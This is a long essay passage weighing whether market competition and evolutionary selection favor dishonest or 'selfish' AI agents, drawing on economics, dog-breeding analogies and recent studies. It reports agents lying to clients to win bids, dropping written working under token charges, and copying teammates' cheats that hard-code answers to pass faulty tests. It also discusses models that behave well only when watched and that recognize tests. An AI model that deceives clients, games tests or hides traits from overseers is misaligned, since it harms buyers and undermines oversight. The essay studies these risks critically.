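The best result available to a less constrained agent is never worse than a more constrained agent's, and it is better whenever the most profitable action is one the more constrained agent isn't allowed to take. This is the reasoning behind the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" in Hendrycks's story, where agents with looser constraints generally do better "because they have more options".

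The inequality doesn't specify how large the advantage is. A purchasing agent might handle 10,000 orders a year, earn $50 on each, and have 20 chances a year to gain an extra $500 by lying to a supplier. The lies would add $10,000 to a profit of $500,000, or 2%. If companies grow in proportion to their profit, the company using this agent might grow by 10.2% a year and an honest rival of the same size by 10%. The dishonest company would need about 380 years to become twice the rival's size. However, a company near bankruptcy might need that $10,000 to survive.

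A real agent also acts on estimates that may be wrong. Suppose suppliers discover 3% of the lies, and each discovery costs the company $50,000 in penalties and lost contracts. A lie that gains $500 then costs $1,500 on average, for a net loss of $1,000. An agent that puts the chance of discovery at 0.5% will expect a cost of only $250 and will tell the lie. Its 20 lies a year lose the company $20,000 on average. An agent with a flat rule against lying would have earned more, because the rule protects the company from the agent's bad estimates.

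The formula also treats an action's payoff as depending only on the action, but in business the payoff often depends on what other people think the agent might have done instead.

### When being bound wins trust

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises to keep quiet, but once free, he would have no reason to keep the promise. Both would be better off if he could bind himself to it. Because the victim can't give up his freedom to testify, the kidnapper may kill him. Schelling similarly argued that a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money.

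An AI agent's freedom to cheat can cost its owner money for the same reason. Suppose a manufacturer and its supplier could save $1 million by planning production together, but only if the manufacturer shares its sales forecasts. The supplier's agent could use those forecasts to raise prices. If the manufacturer knows that the agent can't do this, it shares the forecasts, and the two companies split the savings evenly. Otherwise, it keeps them secret and the supplier loses its $500,000 share, even if its agent would never have abused the information.

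The economist Robert Frank applied this idea to character in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). A person who would feel too guilty to cheat misses some chances to cheat safely, but gains jobs and partnerships if others can recognize the trait. Frank argued that dishonest people don't disappear because recognizing honesty takes effort, and people stop making the effort when nearly everyone is honest.

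In a simple example, two honest agents that trade with each other earn 4 each, and two dishonest ones earn 2 each. When a dishonest agent trades with an honest one, the dishonest agent earns 6 and the honest one earns nothing. If nobody can tell them apart, the dishonest agents always earn more. If honest agents can identify one another by paying 1 for a check, they can trade among themselves and keep 3, while the dishonest ones earn 2. But when more than three quarters of the agents are honest, an honest agent earns more by skipping the check, and dishonest agents again earn more than honest ones. The honest share therefore settles at 75%, or at 90% if a check costs only 0.4. If a check costs 2 or more, honesty has no advantage.

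It is unclear whether AI makes honesty easier to check. A buyer can run a model through thousands of trial cases before signing a contract, which nobody can do with a job applicant. But the buyer learns little from those trials about the private instructions another company will give the same model, and that company can rewrite them overnight. A person's character changes more slowly, which is partly why a reputation for honesty takes years to build.

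Competition could also favor some constraints that make conflicts worse. Schelling's reasoning applies to threats as well as promises, and a company might profit from an agent that visibly can't make concessions or call off a retaliation.

### When buyers can't judge quality

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how bad products can drive out good ones when only the seller knows which is which. His main example was used cars. AI services may be even harder to judge. The owner of a bad car usually finds out within months, but a client may never learn that a legal research agent overlooked an important case.

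Suppose a careful research agent's report costs $80 to produce and is worth $100 to a client, while a careless agent's report costs $40 and is worth $50. If half of the agents are careful and clients can't tell which, a report is worth $75 on average. Clients won't pay the $80 that a careful report costs to produce, so the suppliers of careful agents leave the market. Once clients realize that only careless agents remain, they pay no more than $50.

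If 70% of the agents are careful, a report is worth $85 on average and the careful suppliers can stay in the market. But they earn only $5 a report at that price, while the careless ones earn $45. Every supplier therefore has a strong reason to loosen its agent's rules, and if enough of them do, the market collapses as before. Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and licenses as remedies. A client who can't judge one report may still be able to judge a company's record over a thousand reports.

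Better information doesn't help if the harm falls on people outside the deal. A campaign manager may know that an agent's false claims are winning votes, but the voters it misleads aren't the campaign's customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Liability can make the firm bear some of these losses, as in the previous section's example of human review, but only if someone can prove the harm and bring a case.

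Whether a constraint is profitable depends largely on whom it protects. A rule that stops an agent from deleting its user's files protects the user, who will pay for it. A rule against lying to suppliers helps the user only if suppliers can tell that the agent follows it. A rule against polluting a river benefits neither the user nor the seller, unless they live near the river.

### Simulated markets for arithmetic

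In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested how selection affects AI agents when customers pay for answers regardless of whether they are correct. Each market had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Agents started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors.

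One market fined agents for wrong answers. Another charged them for tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces, but paid for right and wrong answers alike. A neutral condition used no money, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Charges | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per task, first and last round |
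|--|--|--|--|
| Errors fined | 500 per wrong answer | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Tokens charged | 1 per token | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Neutral | None | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

The two markets put nearly equal pressure on their agents at first. With 37% accuracy, the average agent lost about 215 units a round in the first market and 209 in the second. By the end, agents that faced fines were earning about 70 a round, while those that paid for tokens were still losing 60, even after halving their output. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every surviving prompt descended from a single founder.

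Rewriting a prompt could change behavior even without selection, so the neutral condition isolates this effect, which the Price equation treats as change during copying. Accuracy rose to 67% in this condition, but with only ten runs, the rise could be due to chance. If it was real, rewriting tends to make agents more careful. Rewriting would then explain some of the improvement under fines, and selection under token charges would have worked against it. Final accuracy in both markets differed from the neutral condition by more than chance would easily explain. Token use under fines did not, so selection may not have caused its increase.

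Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged agents for tokens, even though accuracy itself carried no charge. Agents that wrote out their working got more answers right but used more tokens, and the correlation between accuracy and token use across all agents was 0.82. Selection for lower token use therefore removed the written working, leaving prompts such as one that began "You are a silent calculator", and accuracy fell as a result.

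This shows selection changing a trait that the market didn't directly price, but it doesn't show that the agents had selfish aims. Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents how the market paid, gave them no feedback and left them no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't know the payment rule either. Pilgrim and colleagues say the outcome resembles selfish behavior in Hendrycks's sense. It does fit his broad definition, because cheap and useless agents spread at the customer's expense, but no agent deceived anyone in order to spread.

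The customer in this market also kept paying for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten. Few real customers would keep paying for arithmetic that bad, though they might if they never checked the work. The market with fines is equally good evidence that selection improves agents when customers penalize errors. Neither market had constrained agents compete with unconstrained ones, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the fourth premise. A rule such as "check every source before answering" uses tokens, and under token charges it would probably disappear along with the working.

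### Sales pitches, campaigns and bids

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked at deception more directly. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another model played 20 members of an audience and chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained the writers on the versions that the majority preferred. In the method that worked better on average, they also trained the writers to predict the audience's comments. The instructions told the writers to stay truthful. These are the main results for that method:

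| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Harm measured | Share of messages, before and after |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7%, 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7%, 4.8% |
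| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8%, 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behavior in the social media posts rose from 1.6% to 1.9% for Qwen and from 1.0% to 1.4% for Llama.

The paper's abstract has more dramatic numbers, including a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those two come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%, and the one that raised deceptive marketing by 14.0% increased sales by 5.9%. The abstract's election figures also combine one model's gain with the other model's harms. The abstract correctly pairs its most alarming figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, with a 7.5% gain in engagement.

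Harm usually rose along with success, but it can't explain most of the gains. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, that would explain only 0.3 points of the 5.9-point rise in its win rate. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation explains at most 3.1 points of a 7.5-point rise. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing. Qwen's sales pitches also became 40% more likely to mislead but won hardly any more often, and Llama's social media posts won more often while containing less disinformation. A company that filtered out the false messages could probably have kept most of the advantage.

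El and Zou also asked people to compare product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. People preferred the later version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the preference wasn't limited to the simulated audience. But the participants didn't buy anything. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the original description had not mentioned. A customer who received a plastic case might return it and leave a bad review, but the experiment didn't include returns or reviews.

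Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can truthfully offer to meet both limits. The client is also an AI model and receives only what the bidders write. A separate model, given the facts, counted the false claims.

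The researchers let an agent review its results and rewrite its strategy once. This was individual learning, since no agents went bankrupt or were copied. When given no instruction about honesty, the six models won between 2% and 10% of their contracts before the revision and between 20% and 48% afterward. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, while the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%.

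Before the revision, when the agents were losing, they already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, and they averaged about 3.3 false claims per session. Afterward, the average rose by about a tenth, to about 3.7, while wins rose more than sixfold, so the agents must have learned something besides lying more often. They may have learned to tell more useful lies, or just to address what the client had asked for. After the revision, agents with explicit permission to deceive did only about four percentage points better on average, and two of the six models did slightly worse with it.

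In a smaller test with ten scenarios, researchers advised some agents to win honestly and others to deceive. Gemini won every contract when advised to be honest. But even agents given this advice made false statements in roughly 40% of their turns, so the comparison is between more and less deceptive agents. When the researchers applied the strategies to nine new scenarios, the Qwen agent advised to deceive won every time, and the one advised to be honest won two thirds of the time. This suggests that a general strategy of telling clients what they want to hear transfers more easily between jobs than a truthful account of one's strengths.

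Agents advised to be honest were told that getting caught would ruin their reputation, but nobody in the simulation could catch them. The client never received the website, so it couldn't discover that the work was late, as a real client would on the fifteenth day. It also never hired the same bidder twice or shared information with other clients. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that they left out long-term reputation. Their result therefore supports the fourth premise for one-time sales of things that buyers can't check, where Akerlof's reasoning already supported it.

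### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one automatic test contained a mistake, so correct code failed it. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognized the test and returned the wrong answer the test required. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete properly. The study included 17 experiments and 20,111 agents.

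When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats in the record still cheated.

Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the code of six neighbors. Vaid instructed one agent in each network to cheat. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

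Cheating spread in these experiments by imitation, not by market selection. No agent went out of business for being honest, and none gained copies or customers by cheating. The models stayed the same throughout, and only the examples they saw changed. Agents imitated some pieces of code more than others, which one could describe as selection among code, but profits played no part in it. In the networks, submissions weren't even labeled as having passed.

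Agents also passed little of the cheating habit on to their successors. A fresh agent with only its predecessor's notes cheated on a new problem 39% of the time if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if not. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. The habit would last longer if a developer trained the next model on the accepted work, a question Vaid leaves open.

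The results still matter to the fourth premise because a buyer who judged these agents by the visible tests would have preferred the cheaters, whose code passed. Hidden tests would have reversed the ranking. The models also differed. One accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A buyer who cared about honest code could therefore have bought it, but only after running a test like Vaid's.

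### What customers and insurers reward

Customers clearly dislike constraints that get in their way for no reason, and competition has weakened one such constraint that protected nobody. Early chatbots sometimes refused harmless requests, such as questions about how to "kill" a frozen program. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised that the new models made fewer unnecessary refusals.

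Businesses also pay for constraints that protect them. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over what its AI assistants produced, as long as the customers used the products' built-in filters. Akerlof described this kind of guarantee. A customer can't easily tell whether a model will reproduce someone else's text, so the seller takes on the risk and requires the customer to use the filters in return.

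Consumers have less reason to care about accuracy if an answer pleases them. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Early trials had suggested that a small group of users liked it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days after people publicly mocked the results. The trials had measured what each user enjoyed, but people complained once they could compare answers and see how indiscriminate the praise was.

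People who aren't customers have no similar protection. In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized pictures of real women without their consent. The users got what they asked for, and the women weren't customers. Pressure on the company came largely from governments, including those of Indonesia and Malaysia, which temporarily blocked the chatbot.

Insurers pay for an agent's failures, so they could base premiums on constraints that customers can't see. In late 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, sought regulators' permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. An exclusion makes a company bear its own losses, but it doesn't give a discount for using a safer agent. Meanwhile, some insurers at Lloyd's of London had begun to cover losses from malfunctioning chatbots through Armilla, a startup that assesses a model before insuring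 it. Such cover could reward stricter constraints directly. But it pays for losses that the policyholder suffers or is liable for, so it gives the policyholder no reason to prevent harm to others for which it can't be held liable.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Public buyers sometimes want fewer limits than the seller does. The clearest example is the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts in detail the department's dispute with Anthropic. In the fall of 2025, the department told the company to drop all restrictions on Claude's use and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable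 for autonomous killing and argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. A month later he told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised concerns like the company's. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time.

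This is roughly what the fourth premise predicts. It also fits the point about outsiders, because the people the two bans protect, such as civilians in a war zone, have no say in the contract. But a buyer can have a good reason to reject a supplier's limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that sided with the department, Thayer (2026) argues that an essential supplier creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". An army that fears its software might stop working during an operation has a reason to choose another product, whatever it thinks of autonomous weapons.

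The courts disagreed about how serious this worry was. In August the district court in San Francisco struck down the measures before it as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. It noted that Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor shut down a model after delivery. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, of Anthropic as a security risk. The majority in the 2–1 decision cited the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The designation keeps contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

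The commercial damage went beyond the Pentagon. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing 50% to 100% of its defense-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. After the September ruling, lawyers suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

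These losses are poor evidence of what customers think of constraints. The partner that served the Food and Drug Administration wasn't building weapons, and it presumably switched because the government had blacklisted its supplier. As the Yale Journal on Regulation points out, the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but instead invoked a rarely used security law. A government blacklisting can frighten away a company's other customers, so the company can lose more business than it would if one customer switched suppliers. The estimates of lost revenue also come from Anthropic, which was suing the government at the time.

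The department still wanted the constrained product. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and officials kept negotiating for a contract after the ban. By April, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, according to news reports cited by the district court.

The disputed restrictions also limited the department more than the agent, since they were contract clauses that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The same model would have behaved the same way without them. The case is therefore evidence about demand for fewer limits on the buyer, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent that lies or breaks the law would outsell one that doesn't.

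By September, according to Reuters, Anthropic was saying the designation had already cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That figure doesn't separate customers who disliked the two bans from customers who feared the government. Measuring the effect of the bans alone would require two suppliers with equally capable models but different constraints, and customers free to choose between them.

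## Whether selection by people produces selfish AI

The fifth premise is that the kinds of AI that spread will work against people even when buyers are free to choose gentle agents. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich have made the best-known objection, using dogs as their main example.

### The dog-breeding objection

Dog breeding satisfies Lewontin's three conditions, because dogs differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and breeders let some dogs reproduce and not others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders avoid breeding a dog that bites people and may have it put down. The three conditions alone therefore aren't enough to predict whether a population will become selfish. The prediction also depends on who decides which individuals reproduce and what those people want.

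Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He relies on Lewontin's conditions, which dog breeding also meets, to argue that AI systems will undergo natural selection. But he relies on what happens in the wild to argue that it will make them selfish, and selection in the wild is blind, meaning that no one with foresight chooses what is copied. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little "theoretical importance" in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree with him about biology, but think the difference is decisive for predicting whether AI will be selfish.

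They propose domestication as a better comparison. Domestication is evolution in which people control reproduction and so decide which variants continue. It comes in degrees, and house cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems have so far been much closer to dogs than to cats. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5, which did not emerge from GPT-4 multiplying in the wild and competing with other models.

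One could still call a domesticated animal's genes selfish and say, for example, that cocker spaniel genes manipulate breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears. Boudry and Friederich find this description misleading, though not strictly wrong, because the breeders' taste in ears already explains the trait.

### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich compare AI with other evolving populations using the idea of a Darwinian space, from Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). A Darwinian space is like a graph with several axes, each measuring one way a population can resemble a textbook case of evolution. Many populations satisfy Lewontin's conditions but lie far from the textbook cases. Some empires, for example, grow at the expense of others without clearly reproducing.

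Evolution needs copying that is accurate but not perfect, because frequent errors destroy improvements and perfect copying leaves no variation to select from. The machinery that copies DNA makes about one error in 100,000 letters, and repair mechanisms then correct nearly all of these errors. Copying a model's file usually introduces no errors, so most variation among AI systems has to come from deliberate changes, such as new training data or a rewritten prompt. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) found that a language model can reproduce itself with heritable variation, but that a lineage that copies itself perfectly no longer evolves.

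AI also differs from animals in how much its lineages borrow from each other. Animals inherit their genes almost entirely from their parents, so their lineages stay separate. Engineers borrow from competitors all the time, so AI lineages mix. Boudry and Friederich's claim that natural selection "loses traction" as a result is doubtful, because bacteria also pass genes between species, and that is one of the main reasons antibiotic resistance spreads so quickly. Borrowing makes it harder to tell which lineage is winning, but it can help a harmful trait spread to all of them.

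They consider foresight the most important axis. Engineers partly understand what a change will do, so they can make large leaps, whereas animals evolve in small steps. People also decide which results to keep, and this matters more. A breeder who had to rely on random mutations could still produce gentle dogs by breeding only the gentle ones.

Boudry and Friederich extend this point to AI that redesigns itself. A very intelligent system would plan its successors, so its evolution would be no more blind than selective breeding. They don't claim this would be safe, since the system could plan for something terrible.

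### What breeders get without wanting it

Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, even when people plan it. Boudry and Friederich themselves point out that breeders have produced vicious fighting dogs, and that an army that keeps whichever AI weapons kill most effectively is domesticating them too. In their view, the result depends entirely on what the breeders want.

But breeders also get traits that none of them wanted. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works toward a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people simply keep the animals they like best and the breed gradually changes. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, he found that unconscious selection had played a fundamental role in domestication, because natural selection continues even in an environment made by people. People liked pugs with flat faces, for example,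 and the dogs ended up with narrow airways and trouble breathing. Owners controlled the dogs' reproduction the whole time, so such control doesn't guarantee that people will foresee the result.

Much of the selection of AI is probably unconscious in Darwin's sense. People keep using an assistant because they enjoy it, and a company keeps an agent because the quarterly figures look good. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. It controlled every copy but hadn't meant to select for flattery. In the simulated market that charged agents for tokens, Pilgrim and colleagues controlled all the copying, and accuracy collapsed because nothing in the market depended on it. Both cases count as domestication by Boudry and Friederich's criterion, but in neither case did the selection take into account the trait that mattered.

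There is good evidence that unconscious selection by people has produced AI that serves them badly, but much weaker evidence that it produces AI that seeks power. An AI that flatters people or calculates badly is still very different from one that resists being switched off.

Boudry and Friederich also point out that competition has sometimes made dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete on safety because passengers care about it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, although early critics expected competition between providers to erode safety standards.

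However, strict regulation contributed to both records, and a plane crash is impossible to overlook. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its workings are hard to understand. They answer that many uses will also bring many kinds of testing, all by people with at least some foresight. Testers are then less likely to all miss the same fault, provided they test for different things.

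### Traits that stay hidden

Hendrycks anticipated part of the objection. An agent that understands how people select may behave well while they are watching. In the competition he describes, a developer that selects for honesty also has rivals that don't, and they could drive it out of business. Dog breeders have neither problem, because a dog can't work out what show judges are looking for, and a breeder doesn't go bankrupt because someone else raises a different breed.

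Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. For the process to be Darwinian, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the one before, while designers failed to notice or to select against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect this.

The reply succeeds against the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing. But flawed training could produce the first selfish agent by accident, and selection would then only have to preserve it. Boudry and Friederich leave aside catastrophes that involve no gradual build-up, because natural selection wouldn't be the cause, though they admit that this distinction would matter little to the victims.

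A trait can also escape notice without any intent to deceive. Barnyard grass, a weed that grows in rice paddies, has come to look very much like young rice in parts of Asia, because for centuries farmers pulled up the seedlings they could recognize and missed the rest. Similarly, a developer who discards every model that fails a safety test keeps the safe models and any that are dangerous only in situations the test doesn't cover.

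The weed had an advantage over most AI models because it could reproduce without human help. Farmers controlled which plants died but not which ones reproduced, whereas a developer usually controls both which models to discontinue and which to copy.

Boudry and Hendrycks also disagree about whether current models deceive in any meaningful sense. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a language model gains no such benefit once it is in use, because its future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. He thinks models produce deceptive text because they learned from people who deceive. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems struggling to survive.

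That is a fair description of most models in use, but it leaves out training. If raters prefer a misleading answer, training strengthens the parameters that produced it, and the developer may build the next model on them. This can happen even if the model has no interest in its own survival. Boudry's best reply is that laboratories retrain models when they notice deception, so the trait usually does a model more harm than good, but this again depends on the laboratories noticing it.

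### Danger without selfishness

Part of the disagreement is over the word "selfish". Boudry and Friederich call an agent selfish if its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. Hendrycks requires only that the agent's behavior spread it at people's expense. A chatbot that spreads because lonely users can't stop talking to it could be selfish in Hendrycks's sense even if it has no goals.

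In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that such products may do social harm and compares them to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as addictive as possible. He attributes the harm to human intentions, such as the wish for profit, rather than to blind evolution. He is right about the cause, but the fifth premise doesn't require blind evolution. It requires only that what spreads through people's choices works against them, as cigarettes did for decades.

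The systems theorist Francis Heylighen gives a reason to doubt the stronger kind of selfishness. An organism has to keep feeding and repairing itself or it dies, so evolution has equipped it with internal drives that anticipate natural selection. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Heylighen argues that language models lack any motive of their own to dominate, because they have no such history, produce things for people and take their goals from users' prompts. This explains why a model might sit idle until somebody uses it. The argument is less reassuring about an agent whose owner has told it to keep a service running no matter what, since the owner has then supplied the motive.

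Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao titled their 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science* *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. Pilgrim and colleagues list it among warnings that AI may evolve in uncontrolled ways. If the danger doesn't depend on selfishness, the comparison with gentle dogs addresses only part of the worry.

Something can be dangerous without having a selfish mind. The rabies virus has no thoughts or wishes, yet it alters the behavior of the mammals it infects in ways that help it spread. An obedient AI weapon can also be dangerous, even though it puts its owner's goals ahead of its own survival. Selecting against selfishness would protect people from an AI that fights to stay switched on, but not from a weapon whose owner wants it to be dangerous, or from a harmful trait that nobody thought to look for.

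### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and people lose control. These closely resemble domestication and blind selection, respectively. They warn that in ecosystems even very simple systems evolve cheating, parasitism and deception.

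One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a computer world that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Small programs in it copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray's original program had 80 instructions. Parasitic mutants with only 45 soon appeared, which couldn't copy themselves alone and used their neighbors' copying code instead. Ray hadn't written any parasites or rewarded parasitism.

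They also argue that some current AI research is moving toward the ecosystem scenario. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code and an archive keeps promising versions as parents for the next round. Boudry considers this ordinary breeding, because an agent's chance of having offspring depends largely on its scores in coding tests that people chose. Both descriptions are partly right, because the designers decided what the agents had to achieve but left them a lot of freedom in how to achieve it.

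In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) have this kind of case in mind when they argue that regulators can't use the distinction without measurable limits. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system around a model, since a harmless model could become part of an arrangement that evolves.

In *Domesticated, Not Feral*, a July 2026 letter to PNAS, Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry exaggerate how close it is. The letter condenses his essay on the magic brooms of Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, and an earlier version appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry stand by their assessment and add that breeding can go wrong even while people remain in charge.

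### Many breeders and open weights

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone can then download, alter and copy the model. Hobbyists, competitors and criminals all choose which versions to keep, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", as the three write in a passage that Boudry quotes.

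Boudry replies that domestication rarely had a central authority. Thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops, and owners bred dogs for herding, hunting, fighting and sitting on laps. He argues that AI is less likely to converge on one selfish type when the people selecting it want different things.

He has a good case about the typical AI system, but the danger may come from the least typical. If one developer in ten thousand selects for agents that break into hospital computers, those agents are dangerous even if every other developer selects for harmless ones. A vicious dog can attack only the people near it, but the owner of such an agent could send it anywhere.

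Breeders with different goals may also reward the same trait. A video platform, a political campaign and a seller of diet pills all want people's attention, for example. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even if a developer selects for docility, a platform may undo that work by later selecting for engagement or for getting past content filters. Boudry answers that these are still people choosing what they want. But the trait may harm people other than those who want it.

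Open weights also make mistakes harder to reverse. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can fix a fault for every customer. If it has published the weights, anyone who prefers the faulty version can keep using it. Someone still has to decide to run each copy, though, so open models do not spread on their own.

### Selecting for abilities that make control harder

The strongest objection to comparing AI with farm animals is that people select them for different traits. Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helps an animal outwit people. People can control animals largely because people are more intelligent, but developers select AI for intelligence, which narrows that advantage. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that thousands of years of breeding made farm animals easier to control, while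 selection for intelligence will make AI more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

The claim that AI will become more able to deceive people is much easier to defend than the claim that it will become more likely to do so. Boudry points out that programmers have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, and that the computers now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He concludes that a drive to dominate doesn't automatically come with intelligence.

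Chess is a convenient example for him because a chess program needs no knowledge beyond the board. An agent that negotiates contracts has to understand what people believe, what they check and what they will tolerate, and the same knowledge would help it deceive them. Selecting agents for negotiating skill therefore makes them more able to deceive, even if it doesn't make them more inclined to. That ability is dangerous if a flaw in training or an owner's instructions lead an agent to use it.

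Breeders can also select for two traits at once. Border collies are among the cleverest dogs and the most responsive to commands because shepherds wanted both. AI companies similarly train their models to be capable and obedient. Boudry cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed companies toward better alignment, since newer models score better on alignment tests. But while shepherds could easily see whether a dog obeyed, a rising test score could mean that models have become more obedient, better at recognizing tests, or both.

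Müller and colleagues argue that as AI systems become more complex, the people selecting them have to judge them by their behavior, because they can't follow what happens inside. Rare failures are easy to miss, both in behavioral tests and in a firm's own experience with its agents.

Boudry replies that breeders chose dogs and crops for millennia without any knowledge of genetics. He and Friederich acknowledge that crops sometimes turned poisonous as a result. American breeders released the Lenape potato in 1967 because it made excellent chips, but it turned out to contain dangerous amounts of a natural toxin, and growers had to give it up within a few years. They could do so because a potato variety disappears when people stop planting it. Breeding is therefore a reassuring precedent for AI only as long as people can withdraw harmful AI systems as easily.

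### How much correction is enough

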